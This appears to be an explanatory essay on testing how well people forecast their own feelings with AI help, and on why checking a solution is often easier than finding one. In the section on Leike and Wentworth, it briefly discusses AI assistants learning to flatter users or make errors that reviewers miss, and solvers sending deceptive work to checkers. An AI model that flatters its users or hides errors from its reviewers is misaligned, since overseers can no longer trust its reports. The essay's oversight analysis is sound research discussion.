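Absolute accuracy is how close a forecast comes to the rating that the person later gives. Relative accuracy is how well a set of forecasts gets the order right, so that the days, options or people with the higher forecasts also turn out to have the higher ratings. Suppose Nadia and her sister each predict how much Nadia will enjoy three trial days at work, on a scale from 0 to 10:

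| Trial day | Nadia's forecast | Her sister's forecast | Nadia's rating that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing the ward | 9 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Training hospital staff | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Working in a private clinic | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |

Nadia's forecasts of how much she will enjoy each day's work are always 3 points too high, but they rank the days correctly. Her sister's forecasts of Nadia's enjoyment are off by only 1 point on average, but they rank the days in reverse. If Nadia only wants to choose the work she will enjoy most, her own forecasts are more useful.

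Ranking two options correctly isn't enough when the better one has drawbacks. Suppose Nadia predicts that her satisfaction would be 9 in the job in the other city and 5 on the ward, when it would really be 7 and 6.5. She has ranked them correctly, but she might accept a pay cut and move away from her friends for half a point of satisfaction, expecting to gain four.

Mathieu and Gosling reanalysed 16 studies in which 1,074 people predicted their feelings about an event and reported them afterwards. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, they found that people's relative accuracy was better than their absolute accuracy. Gosling gives the example of an HIV testing clinic. Its clients may generally overestimate how much a positive result will upset them, but their forecasts can still help the clinic identify those who will be most upset.

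### The classic errors

In one study, university students expected that being randomly assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory would greatly affect how happy they were a year later. After a year, students in the two kinds of dormitory were almost equally happy. Wilson and Gilbert list similar results for professors, who overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being refused a permanent post, and for people two months after a break-up. Psychologists use the term "impact bias" for this tendency to overestimate the strength and duration of future feelings.

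People mispredict their feelings partly because, when they imagine an event, they forget what else will be going on. A football fan who pictures a victory leaves out the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. People also underestimate how quickly they will explain a setback to themselves and recover. In one experiment, people who failed to get a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if a single erratic interviewer had rejected them than if a panel had. They hadn't foreseen that one person's verdict would be easier to dismiss.

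An assistant could ask questions aimed at either cause, but the two kinds of question may not work equally well. Wilson and Gilbert report that football fans made more moderate forecasts after thinking about what else they would be doing. But Walsh and Ayton note in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (2009) that such exercises had little effect when people predicted life with an illness. Asking people to think about how they would adapt worked better.

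Researchers disagree about how large the impact bias is. Levine, Lench and colleagues argue that many studies asked people to predict their feelings about an event and later asked how they felt in general. If Nadia predicts that losing the job offer would make her feel 2 out of 10, she may mean her feelings about the offer, but her later rating of 6 may describe her life in general that week. In their analysis, forecasts were more accurate when people reported their feelings about the event, or reported them immediately. Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Levine and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they made the changes their critics wanted. Testers can avoid a mismatch between the questions by using the same wording before and after the event.

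### Ordinary days

Most of these studies concern rare events, but people make many more forecasts about ordinary ones. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 adults predict their feelings for the coming week and, every evening, for the next day. Their phones prompted them nine times a day to rate how they felt at that moment, and each evening to rate how they had felt that day. At the end they rated the whole week. The table shows how far the average forecast exceeded the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100.

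| Forecast | Compared with ratings in the moment | Compared with a rating when the day or week was over |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings tomorrow | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Negative feelings tomorrow | 5.7 | −0.2 |
| Positive feelings next week | 3.3 | −2.2 |
| Negative feelings next week | 16.0 | 8.1 |

Chance could explain the two negative figures. Moeck and colleagues conclude that people's predictions are reasonably accurate in everyday life, except that people expect a worse week than they get.

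That conclusion is true of the averages, where forecasts that are too high cancel out those that are too low. Individual forecasts were much less accurate. When people expected to feel 10 points more positive than usual the next day, they later rated that day only about 3 points above their usual level. By a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings, a forecast of the next day's positive feelings typically missed by about 14 points. A person who knew her own average and predicted it every day would have missed by about 11.

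People could improve their absolute accuracy by predicting moods closer to their usual one, much as event forecasters improve by assuming that little will change. But they would lose some of the information their forecasts contained about which days would be better. If someone expects a day 10 points above normal, the best forecast would be about 3 points above normal.

In a second study by the same researchers, 69 people named each morning the event they were least looking forward to. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated their negative feelings about it by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15.

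### Asking someone who is already there

Nadia could ask somebody who does a job instead of imagining it herself. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes two experiments by Gilbert and colleagues (2009). In the first, 33 female students each had a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Some forecast their enjoyment from the man's photo and profile, and others from a single report of how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Before the date, each woman also saw the information she had missed. The women who forecast from a report made errors half as large as those who forecast from the photo and profile.

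In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if a reader of their writing gave them an unflattering personality type. Students who knew only how another student had reacted made predictions that were 63 per cent closer to how they later felt than the predictions of students who had read descriptions of the types. Few people expect this, and three quarters of the women in the first experiment thought the profile would have helped them more.

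These were small experiments about brief events. People may differ more in how much they enjoy a job than in how much they enjoy five minutes with the same man. The other person's experience also has to be recent. In *Pleasure by Proxy* (Lambert, 2010), Gilbert says that people remember past happiness poorly but can say how happy they are right now. Nadia should therefore ask one of the company's trainers how she feels today, not how she liked her first year.

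Outside a laboratory, Nadia will also know the salary, the city and the length of the commute, and may trust her imagination more than the trainer's answer. Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people to imagine a year with a chronic illness. One group learned only that patients rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average, another read only a description of kidney disease and dialysis, and a third got both. The group with only the patients' rating predicted the most happiness for themselves, though still less than 6.5. The group with both predicted less, and the group with only the description predicted the least. None of them became ill, so the study could compare their forecasts only with the patients' average. But the results suggest that people give good evidence from others too little weight once they can picture the details.

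An assistant could collect such reports for Nadia, which would improve the forecast she makes with its help. She would have learned something only if, next time, without the assistant, she thought to ask someone who holds the job now and believed the answer.

### Testing forecasts about oneself and about a friend

Student nurses would suit a test of whether an AI assistant helps people get better at predicting their own mood, because they move through several wards during their training and can rate their mood on each. Researchers could randomly assign students during their first placements to discuss their forecasts with an assistant, to compare their forecasts with their later ratings without AI, or to do something unrelated. A few weeks later, all the students would predict, without AI, their average mood on each of their next four wards. They would then rate their mood during each placement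 when prompted by phone at random moments.

The testers would then calculate the average size of each student's prediction errors and the share of pairs of wards that she put in the right order. They could also ask her for the probability that her average will be above 60, and grade the answer with the Brier score. The difference between the groups on each score would give an Epistemic Transfer Effect for that score.

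A student's errors are hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is the forecast that she will feel as she usually does, which was hard to beat in the study by Moeck and colleagues. Another is the average rating that earlier students gave the same ward. If students who practised with the assistant learned only to repeat one of these forecasts, they would have gained a useful habit but no special insight into themselves.

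Each student could predict a consenting friend's ratings as well as her own, to test forecasts about other people. The friend would answer privately and never see the forecasts. The access regime would have to specify whether the two may talk about the coming week, and what the student may tell an assistant about her friend during practice.

People often judge others' wellbeing by imagining themselves in the same position. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of this research, describes a study in which dialysis patients' mood averaged 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Healthy people averaged 0.8, but thought their mood would average −0.4 if they were patients. In another study, donors estimated that homeless people would rate psychological needs, such as a sense of purpose, at 6.8 out of 10, well below physical needs such as food. Homeless people rated both at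 about 8.5.

The test should therefore also ask the student how she herself would feel in her friend's week. If her forecasts for her friend predict the friend's actual feelings no better than these answers do, she is only projecting. The friend's own forecasts would be a harder standard. A student whose forecasts were more accurate than those would know something about her friend that the friend did not.

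### The nearest evidence with AI

No well-known experiment seems to have tested whether people predict feelings better after practising with an AI assistant. The closest studies measure other things.

The largest study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. In the control group, 59.5 per cent said the same, which suggests that some people say yes readily or were thinking of small tips about a hobby. People followed advice on serious matters about as often as advice on trivial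 ones.

The conversations about problems lowered wellbeing for a time, but by the follow-up it no longer differed from the control group's. This trial measures how readily people act on advice and how they feel afterwards. Nobody made a forecast, so it can't show whether the conversations helped people predict what would make them happy. It also can't show that talking to an AI has no effect on wellbeing, because the control group talked to one too. Two or three weeks is too short for someone like Nadia to change jobs and find out whether it was a good idea.

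The second study, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), tests the AI's knowledge of people. It asked Americans which of two invented life stories they would prefer for themselves, and gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4. The stories differed in income, length of life, work and family. Two randomly chosen people agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, a correlation of 0.22. The model's correlation with a person was 0.33, or 0.36 when it reasoned before answering, which corresponds to agreement on about 66 to 68 per cent of pairs.

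A person's own earlier answer predicted their later choice better than the model's answer did. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later chose the same life 74 per cent of the time. The model did well because it usually picked the life that most people preferred, and because its answers varied less at random. Giving the model the person's age, family situation and attitudes to work, money and risk made no meaningful difference. So its success doesn't show that an assistant could work out what suits Nadia in particular.

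These choices were also between imaginary lives. If people overestimate how much money or a long life would add to their happiness, a model that predicts their choices will reproduce the mistake. GPT-5.4's answers would be a good comparison in a test of forecasts about a friend, since they show how accurate someone could be by knowing only what people are like in general.

Some studies have models estimate wellbeing, but these too measure the model's skill. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), six models guessed survey respondents' life satisfaction from their profiles. The models largely reproduced the differences between social groups, but their guesses were much less spread out than the real answers. Someone who relied on such guesses could underestimate how unhappy a friend was. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports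 that four models gave too little weight to how free people felt, and that three of them gave too much weight to education. Either error could matter to someone comparing a prestigious job with one that lets her plan her own day.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks (2026) had models rate how wins and losses in gambling and share trading would feel, and looked at whether the models used those ratings in their own choices. This is even further from measuring a person's skill at forecasting wellbeing.

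### Which feelings to measure

In the table from Moeck and colleagues, the accuracy of people's forecasts depends on which rating they are compared with. People overestimated their negative feelings by 8 points compared with their rating of the whole week, and by 16 points compared with their ratings in the moment. Relative accuracy differed too. People with more positive forecasts than others also reported better moments, but forecasts didn't significantly predict how people rated the week afterwards. A programming error had reduced the number of whole-week ratings, so the study may have had too few to detect a link.

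Memory is one reason people's ratings in the moment differ from their later summaries. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study in which patients judged the pain of a colonoscopy mainly by its worst moment and its last few minutes. Similarly, someone whose job has dull mornings and a cheerful team lunch every Friday could rate it badly in the moment but well in a weekly summary.

Which of the two measures is right depends on the purpose. If Nadia wants her working days to feel pleasant, the testers should ask her during those days. If she wants to be able to say that she has a good career, they should ask about that, even though memory and pride may influence her answer. They must not collect five measures and then report only the one on which the assistant did best.

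A person's rating can also change when the feeling has not. Suppose Nadia predicts that her wellbeing will be at 6 in a year. During that year she spends a month under a dreadful manager, and afterwards she feels exactly as she had predicted. But an ordinary day now seems good by comparison, so she rates it 7. The test would record an error of 1 point although her forecast was right. Walsh and Ayton note that people may reinterpret a scale after living through an event, and they give this as one reason to compare forecasts with other people's ratings.

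A change in how people use a rating scale is hard to tell apart from a failure of memory. In a study that Happier Lives Institute describes, kidney transplant patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100, but it rose by 15. They also remembered their life before the operation as much worse than they had rated it at the time. They may have forgotten how they felt, or begun to use the lower numbers differently.

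Testers could have participants rate a few described lives before and after the study, such as that of a nurse who likes her colleagues but sleeps badly. If a participant gave the nurse 5 the first time and 6 the second, that would suggest the participant was using the scale differently. Random assignment also helps, because a shift that affects all groups equally cancels out when testers compare them. A shift caused by the assistant wouldn't cancel out, for example if it taught people to describe their moods in finer detail.

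### Experiences that change what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a deeper problem about what she calls transformative experiences, which teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and also change what she most cares about. Her main example is having a child. Mathony and Messerli (2022) set out her argument in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*. People facing a big decision try to imagine what each future would be like and how good it would be for them. Before a transformative experience, they can't imagine what that future would be like because they have never had anything like it. Even if they could, they would judge it by their present values, which the experience will change.

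Paul also doubts that people can use others' reports to predict their own experience. A friend may love being a parent, but someone deciding whether to have a child doesn't know which of the differences between them matter. Gilbert takes nearly the opposite view, that people's sources of pleasure and pain are so alike that a neighbour's report is a better predictor than one's own guess. His experiments support this for speed dates and personality feedback, which hardly change anybody's values.

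Mathony and Messerli tested Paul's claim with a meta-analysis of studies in which people predicted their happiness. They reasoned that if transformative experiences were especially hard to imagine, forecasts about them should be less accurate than forecasts about events such as a football match. They found that people predicted both kinds about equally badly, and concluded that being transformative isn't what makes an experience hard to predict.

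This is useful evidence, but the comparison assumes that the two kinds of event don't differ in other ways that affect accuracy. Wellbeing after a serious illness may be easier to forecast than wellbeing after a football match for other reasons. The result also doesn't address Paul's argument about changing values. Suppose Nadia now cares most about looking after patients, and correctly predicts that after two years at the training company she will care more about influence and rate her life at 8. Her forecast would get a perfect score, but she would still have to decide whether to base her choice on the values she has today or the ones she would acquire, and no later rating can answer that question.

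### The job she didn't take

Nadia can rate only the job she takes, so testers cannot check whether she ranked her options correctly. This limit also distorts her forecast for that job, which testers can check.

Suppose she has three job offers, and would be equally satisfied with each, at 6 out of 10. She doesn't know this. Her forecasts are unbiased, so they are too high as often as too low, with errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. She takes the job with the highest forecast. The largest of three such errors averages 3 / (2√π), or about 0.85, so the job she chooses will look on average like

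6 + 0.85 = 6.85

She will then feel 6 and be disappointed by 0.85 points, although none of her forecasts was biased. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. It happens because the highest forecast tends to be the one with the most favourable error. The expected disappointment would be 0.56 points with two jobs and 1.54 with ten.

An assistant that found Nadia more jobs to consider could therefore make her look like a worse forecaster, even if it led her to a better job. The curse can also look like an impact bias. It can't explain the dormitory result, because students were assigned their rooms at random. But Moeck and colleagues asked people for the event they were least looking forward to that day, which selected the event with the gloomiest forecast. This selection may explain part of the small error in those forecasts.

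Nadia can correct for the curse by moving each forecast towards the average for jobs of that kind, and by moving the uncertain ones further. Say that her satisfaction would average 6 across such jobs, with a standard deviation of 1. She forecasts 6.8 for the ward, which she knows well, with an error of 0.5, and 7.2 for the unfamiliar company, with an error of 1.5. The share of each forecast's distance from the average that she should keep is 1 / (1 + error²), which is 0.80 for the ward and 0.31 for the company. The corrected forecasts are

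ward: 6 + 0.80 × 0.8 = 6.64

company: 6 + 0.31 × 1.2 = 6.37

With this correction, the ward is ahead. A person could learn the correction from an assistant and later apply it on her own, at least roughly, by being more suspicious of high hopes for things she knows little about.

Testers can avoid the curse by scoring forecasts for options that people didn't choose. The student nurses would make such forecasts for their rotations. For small choices, such as films or afternoon activities, testers can have people make forecasts for several options and then assign them one at random. Testers can't assign careers this way. They could ask people who took the other job, but those people chose it and may be better suited to it than Nadia.

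Random assignment also has a drawback, because choosing something can change how people feel about it. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often happier with choices they can't reverse, because they work harder to make the best of them. A student assigned to a ward may feel differently about it than if she had chosen it over another.

### Whether accuracy makes people better off

People rely on predictions of how they will feel (affective forecasts) when they decide whom to marry or what career to pursue, so bad forecasts should lead to worse lives. Wilson and Gilbert give the example of patients with severe digestive disorders, who may refuse a helpful operation because they underestimate how well they would adapt to an ostomy bag. People who expect too much from cosmetic surgery may be too willing to have it.

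But people's exaggerated forecasts of their feelings may do some good. Wilson and Gilbert leave open whether this impact bias helps people by making them work harder for what they want and avoid what they fear. If Nadia knew that a promotion would lift her mood for only a few weeks, she might not apply, and might miss its other benefits. The bias may also cause needless dread.

Colombo, Fernández-Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Affective Forecasting*, suggest that overestimating one's future good feelings protects mental health. They asked 85 students in Spain to predict their feelings over two weeks and then to report them three times a day. The students who overestimated their positive feelings had higher wellbeing and resilience than the others, and kept up more positive feelings under stress. On average, though, students underestimated their positive feelings, predicting 50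 out of 100 and reporting 56.

This doesn't show that the error itself helped. Colombo and colleagues measured bias as the forecast minus the experience, so students with high forecasts tended to have a high bias too. The forecasts alone correlated with wellbeing (0.53 for self-acceptance), perhaps because contented people expect good things. The students also made their forecasts on a 20-item questionnaire but reported their feelings on a single scale, so some of the gap may come from the change of instrument. A hopeful forecast may also improve the feeling it predicts (see "How a prediction about oneself can make itself true").

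Some optimism may be protective, and it need not lead to bad decisions. If Nadia overestimates every job by 2 points, she will still choose the right one, and she can look forward to it more than the facts justify. Errors can lead to bad choices when they differ between options, as when someone has inflated hopes for an unfamiliar job or an exaggerated fear of an operation. An assistant that taught people to rank their options correctly might give them most of the benefit of accuracy without making them gloomier.

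Researchers could test whether practice at predicting wellbeing helps people by adding forecasts to a trial like the one by Luettgau and colleagues. One randomly chosen group would practise ranking its options, another would practise predicting exact levels of wellbeing, and a third would do neither. If the second group made the most accurate forecasts a year later but was no happier than the third, its members would have learned about themselves but benefited little from it.

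## Why checking a solution is often easier than finding one

Checking a solution can take far less work than finding it, so when people have to solve a problem, testers can often score their solutions at once. To score a forecast, testers have to wait to see what happens or how somebody feels. The ease of checking is also one reason people hand work to an AI assistant. Nadia may struggle to draw up a month of night shifts for 30 nurses, but she can quickly see whether a proposed rota leaves a night uncovered.

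### A puzzle with 40 numbers

Suppose Nadia has 40 twelve-digit numbers and has to find some that add up to exactly a given total. She can include or leave out each number, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible selections, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tried a million a second could need nearly 13 days. But if a friend proposes a selection, Nadia only has to add up at most 40 numbers and compare the result with the total.

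Computer scientists call this the subset-sum problem, and they know faster methods than trying every selection. A computer can split the list into two halves of 20, work out the million or so sums that each half can produce, and look for a pair of sums that adds up to the total. This takes seconds. But with this method every extra number multiplies the work by about 1.4, so a list of 200 numbers would take far too long. Checking a selection from that list would still take fewer than 200 additions.

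The friend might instead tell Nadia that *no* selection gives the total. Nobody knows a general way to back up such a claim with evidence that is as quick to check.

### NP, and what remains unproved

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. Subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether any selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given total, belongs to NP. The evidence for a "yes" is the selection itself.

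P is the class of problems that a computer can *solve* quickly without any evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Subset-sum is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a quick method for it would give a quick method for every other problem in NP.

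Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some solutions are harder to find than to check. Nobody has proved it, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved on 28 November. A proof may be coming. In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

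Nadia couldn't use even that proof to tell whether a particular list of 40 numbers was hard, because the proof would concern the hardest cases of a problem as the cases get longer.

### A gap that mathematicians have proved

In matrix multiplication, checking an answer is certainly easier than finding one. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. For grids with n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. Mathematicians began finding faster methods in 1969, and many expected the best possible method to need only about n² operations.

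They were wrong. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI released a proof on 24 November that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so the work grows as about n^2.25. Half of this result is a faster way of multiplying, which outside researchers have since proved independently. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), by one of these researchers, gives an explicit algorithm. The other half matters more here because it shows that no method has a smaller exponent, including methods that nobody has thought of yet.

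Checking a product takes less. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test whether a grid C really is the product of A and B without multiplying them:

1. Choose a column r of n random 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two answers differ.

Each step multiplies a grid by a single column, which takes about n² operations. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose an assistant's answer, C, has 51 as the last entry instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), multiplying it by B and then by A gives (22, 50), while multiplying it by C gives (22, 51), so the test catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the test misses the error.

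The test never rejects a correct product, and it misses a wrong one at most half the time. To see why, let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has some entry d that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if D times r is zero in every row. In row i, D times r equals

d × rⱼ + (a sum that depends only on the other entries of r)

Whatever the other entries are, at most one of the two choices rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1 can make this zero. Each choice has probability one half, so the chance of a miss is at most one half. The chance of a miss in all of 20 independent trials is at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

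Twenty trials still take only a fixed multiple of n² operations, so for large enough grids checking takes fewer operations than any possible method of multiplying. The proved advantage grows slowly, doubling each time n grows 16-fold. The practical advantage is bigger, since Maier doesn't expect the new result to change how computers multiply. For n = 10,000, the ordinary method takes about 2 trillion additions and multiplications, while 20 trials of Freivalds' test take about 12 billion.

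### A counterexample that took a day to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can undo the map near any point. The conjecture is that a single polynomial map then undoes it everywhere.

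In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The counterexample consists of three formulas in three variables. A mathematician can check it by confirming that the determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output. The web page *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes the formulas and a short program that verifies them. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof dated the day of the announcement.

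In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) remarked that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. It is quick to verify partly because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. If the conjecture had been true, no number of examples would have established it, and mathematicians would have needed a proof that might have taken years to check.

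### The argument that evaluation is easier than generation

These are all mathematical problems, but many people think checking is easier than finding in most other kinds of work too. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues for this view. Leike, who was then leading research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, hoped that AI could do much of this research while people evaluated it. That would save effort only if evaluating research is easier than producing it.

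Most of the essay's examples are familiar. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. Companies spend far less time judging their employees than the employees spend working.

Leike's most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large conference on machine learning. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12. When separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. The agreement above chance shows that reviewers notice something real in 12 hours, though perhaps not very much.

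Evaluating a solution is easier than finding one when four conditions hold:

1. There is a clear standard for what counts as a solution.
2. The solution comes with the evidence that a checker needs.
3. The checker can see the errors.
4. Checking costs less than searching.

The subset-sum puzzle meets all four. Other kinds of work meet only some of them:

| Solution | Clear standard | Comes with evidence | Errors visible | Cheaper to check |
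|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge design | Mostly | Yes | Mostly, to engineers | Yes |
| Security audit that finds no flaws | Partly | No | Often not | Often not |
| Life plan | No | Very little | Mostly years later | No |
| Long proof that no computer has checked | Yes | Yes | Mostly, to experts | Usually, but still slow |

Engineers use a bridge design's drawings and calculations to check it against the loads it must carry. They don't need to repeat the designer's search through other designs. But their check can miss a problem that the standard leaves out. London's Millennium Bridge closed two days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed sideways when crowds walked across it, an effect the design codes of the time didn't cover.

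A security auditor who finds a way to break into a computer system can prove it by breaking in. If she finds none, proving that the system is secure is like proving that no selection of numbers gives the total, because the evidence would have to cover every possible attack. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build although anyone can quickly check that it works. But a site with a security hole can work perfectly for ordinary visitors. Leike accepts that code is harder to judge if its author wanted to hide something and the reviewer can't safely run it. Rewriting the code from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw.

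Now suppose an assistant writes Nadia a ten-year plan in a minute, in which she takes the training job, saves for a flat and returns to the hospital as a senior manager. She can check in an evening that the savings add up, and testers could score the plan's forecasts once the outcomes are known (see "Predicting events after AI help"). But there is no clear standard for judging the plan as a whole, because what she wants from work may change, and she would discover many of its faults only by living it.

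A mathematical proof has the clearest standard, since each step must follow from earlier ones and everything the reader needs should be on the page. People still miss errors. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers in October after a sign error was found. Nobody had formalised the proofs, which would have meant rewriting them in a language that lets a computer check every step.

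The proof about matrix multiplication is 111 pages long, and OpenAI formalised its main result. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how the website's auditors rebuilt the formal version, which is about 258,000 lines long, and confirmed it with two separate checking programs. Readers who trust such programs don't have to follow the argument, but they still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Maier read the formal theorem's statement and noticed that it leaves out division, which the paper's own theorem allows. The formal version covers the exponent of 9/4, but not the paper's exact bound for each size of grid.

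### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that people believe checking a solution is generally easier than finding one because they think of the wrong examples. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore show that checking is easier than finding among problems with easily checked solutions, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim".

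He gives a counterexample from computing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Leike also mentions exceptions. People write their own signatures without effort, but telling a genuine signature from a forgery takes skill.

Several commenters on Wentworth's essay replied that his example leaves out the evidence. If the person who writes the program must also supply a proof that it stops, the checker only has to check the proof. Another commenter gave the example of a number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone can multiply 101 by 103 to get 10,403, but someone who sees only 10,403 has to search for the factors, and with numbers hundreds of digits long the search can be impractical. If the factors come with the number, checking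 is easy. This is a good answer for programs and numbers, and it suggests that people should ask an assistant for its evidence as well as its solution. It doesn't help with a life plan, because nobody knows what evidence would show whether the plan is good.

Another reply was that the checker can refuse doubtful cases. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high doesn't have to measure one that barely reaches six inches, because she can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a checker can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. But a solver who wants to deceive her will send something that looks obviously right.

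A solution can mislead the person checking it even if no one intended it to. *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposes handing alignment research to AI, and one commenter objected that choosing whatever looks promising to a reviewer also rewards whatever fools the reviewer. An assistant trained on users' approval could learn to make errors that users don't notice, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter them.

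The people who replied to Wentworth also disagreed about software security. One said that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody points out. He had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking code that misbehaves, and found that lay people could recognise the trick soon after someone explained it. This suggests that one AI could help people check another's work. A second commenter answered that people can confirm and repair one hole after another without ever knowing that they have found them all. Both points are correct, because an AI critic can improve people's checks but can't guarantee that the code is safe.

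Part of the dispute comes from confusing "checking is easier than finding" with "checking is easy". In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suspects that the things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard and a refrigerator, have flaws buyers don't notice. A defender of Leike's view can agree and point out that finding the flaws in a refrigerator would still be easier than building a better one.

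Which claim matters depends on how much harm an unnoticed error would do. If Nadia asks an assistant for ten ideas for a training session, she saves time even if she overlooks one bad idea. If it calculates a patient's dose, easier checking helps only if she catches the errors. Wentworth is right that no general law guarantees she will. Leike's claim is still a good guide to tasks that meet the four conditions, but experiments are needed to measure how often people catch errors (see "Testing whether people can tell right solutions from wrong ones").

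### Scoring the solutions people find

When a task has a clear standard, testers can score thousands of solutions without solving any of the problems themselves. They can also make new tasks easily by starting from the answer. For a small subset-sum puzzle, they write down ten numbers, pick some of them and use their sum as the target. Ten numbers have 1,024 possible selections, enough to make most people look for a shortcut. Testers can give every participant new puzzles and have a program accept any selection that adds up to the target, even one they didn't have in mind.

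Rotas, budgets and solutions to logic puzzles are often easier to check than to produce. This is almost as true of short computer programs, but testers can run them on only some of the possible inputs, so a faulty program may pass.

Scoring takes much more work without a clear standard. Suppose 400 people each write ten career plans for imaginary clients, and two experts each spend 20 minutes on every plan. The marking would take about 2,700 hours. The experts would sometimes disagree, which would make a real difference between groups harder to detect. They might also give higher marks to plans written in an assistant's fluent style. People who had practised with the assistant could pick up that style without planning any better, and hiding which group wrote each plan wouldn't fully solve the problem.

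Testers may prefer to score only what has a clear standard, such as whether a plan's budget covers the rent and whether the client would meet the application deadlines. That would make the test practical to run, but its result would apply only to budgets and deadlines.

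## Testing whether people can tell right solutions from wrong ones

In a checking test, people see a mix of correct and incorrect solutions and decide which to accept. For example, a participant might get 60 worked comparisons of two pensions, half of them containing an error, and accept or reject each one. People need to be able to spot errors when an AI assistant does the work and they only approve the result.

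Two rates describe how well a person tells right solutions from wrong ones. The catch rate is the share of incorrect solutions she rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions she rejects. Neither means much alone, because someone can catch every error by rejecting everything or avoid false rejections by accepting everything. Testers can subtract the false rejection rate from the catch rate. The difference is zero for anyone who uses either strategy, and about zero for anyone who rejects solutions at random.

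### Why plain accuracy misleads

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 solutions, of which 5 per cent are wrong. A checker catches 80 per cent of the wrong solutions and rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Incorrect solutions | 10 | 40 | 50 |

She judges 855 + 40 = 895 solutions correctly, or 89.5 per cent. Someone who accepts every solution without reading it judges 95 per cent correctly.

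The careful checker has lower accuracy overall, although she cut the number of errors that get through from 50 to 10. She caught 40 errors but wrongly rejected 95 correct solutions, so her checking is worthwhile if missing an error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct solution. That is surely true when checking a patient's dose, but perhaps not when checking ideas for a training session.

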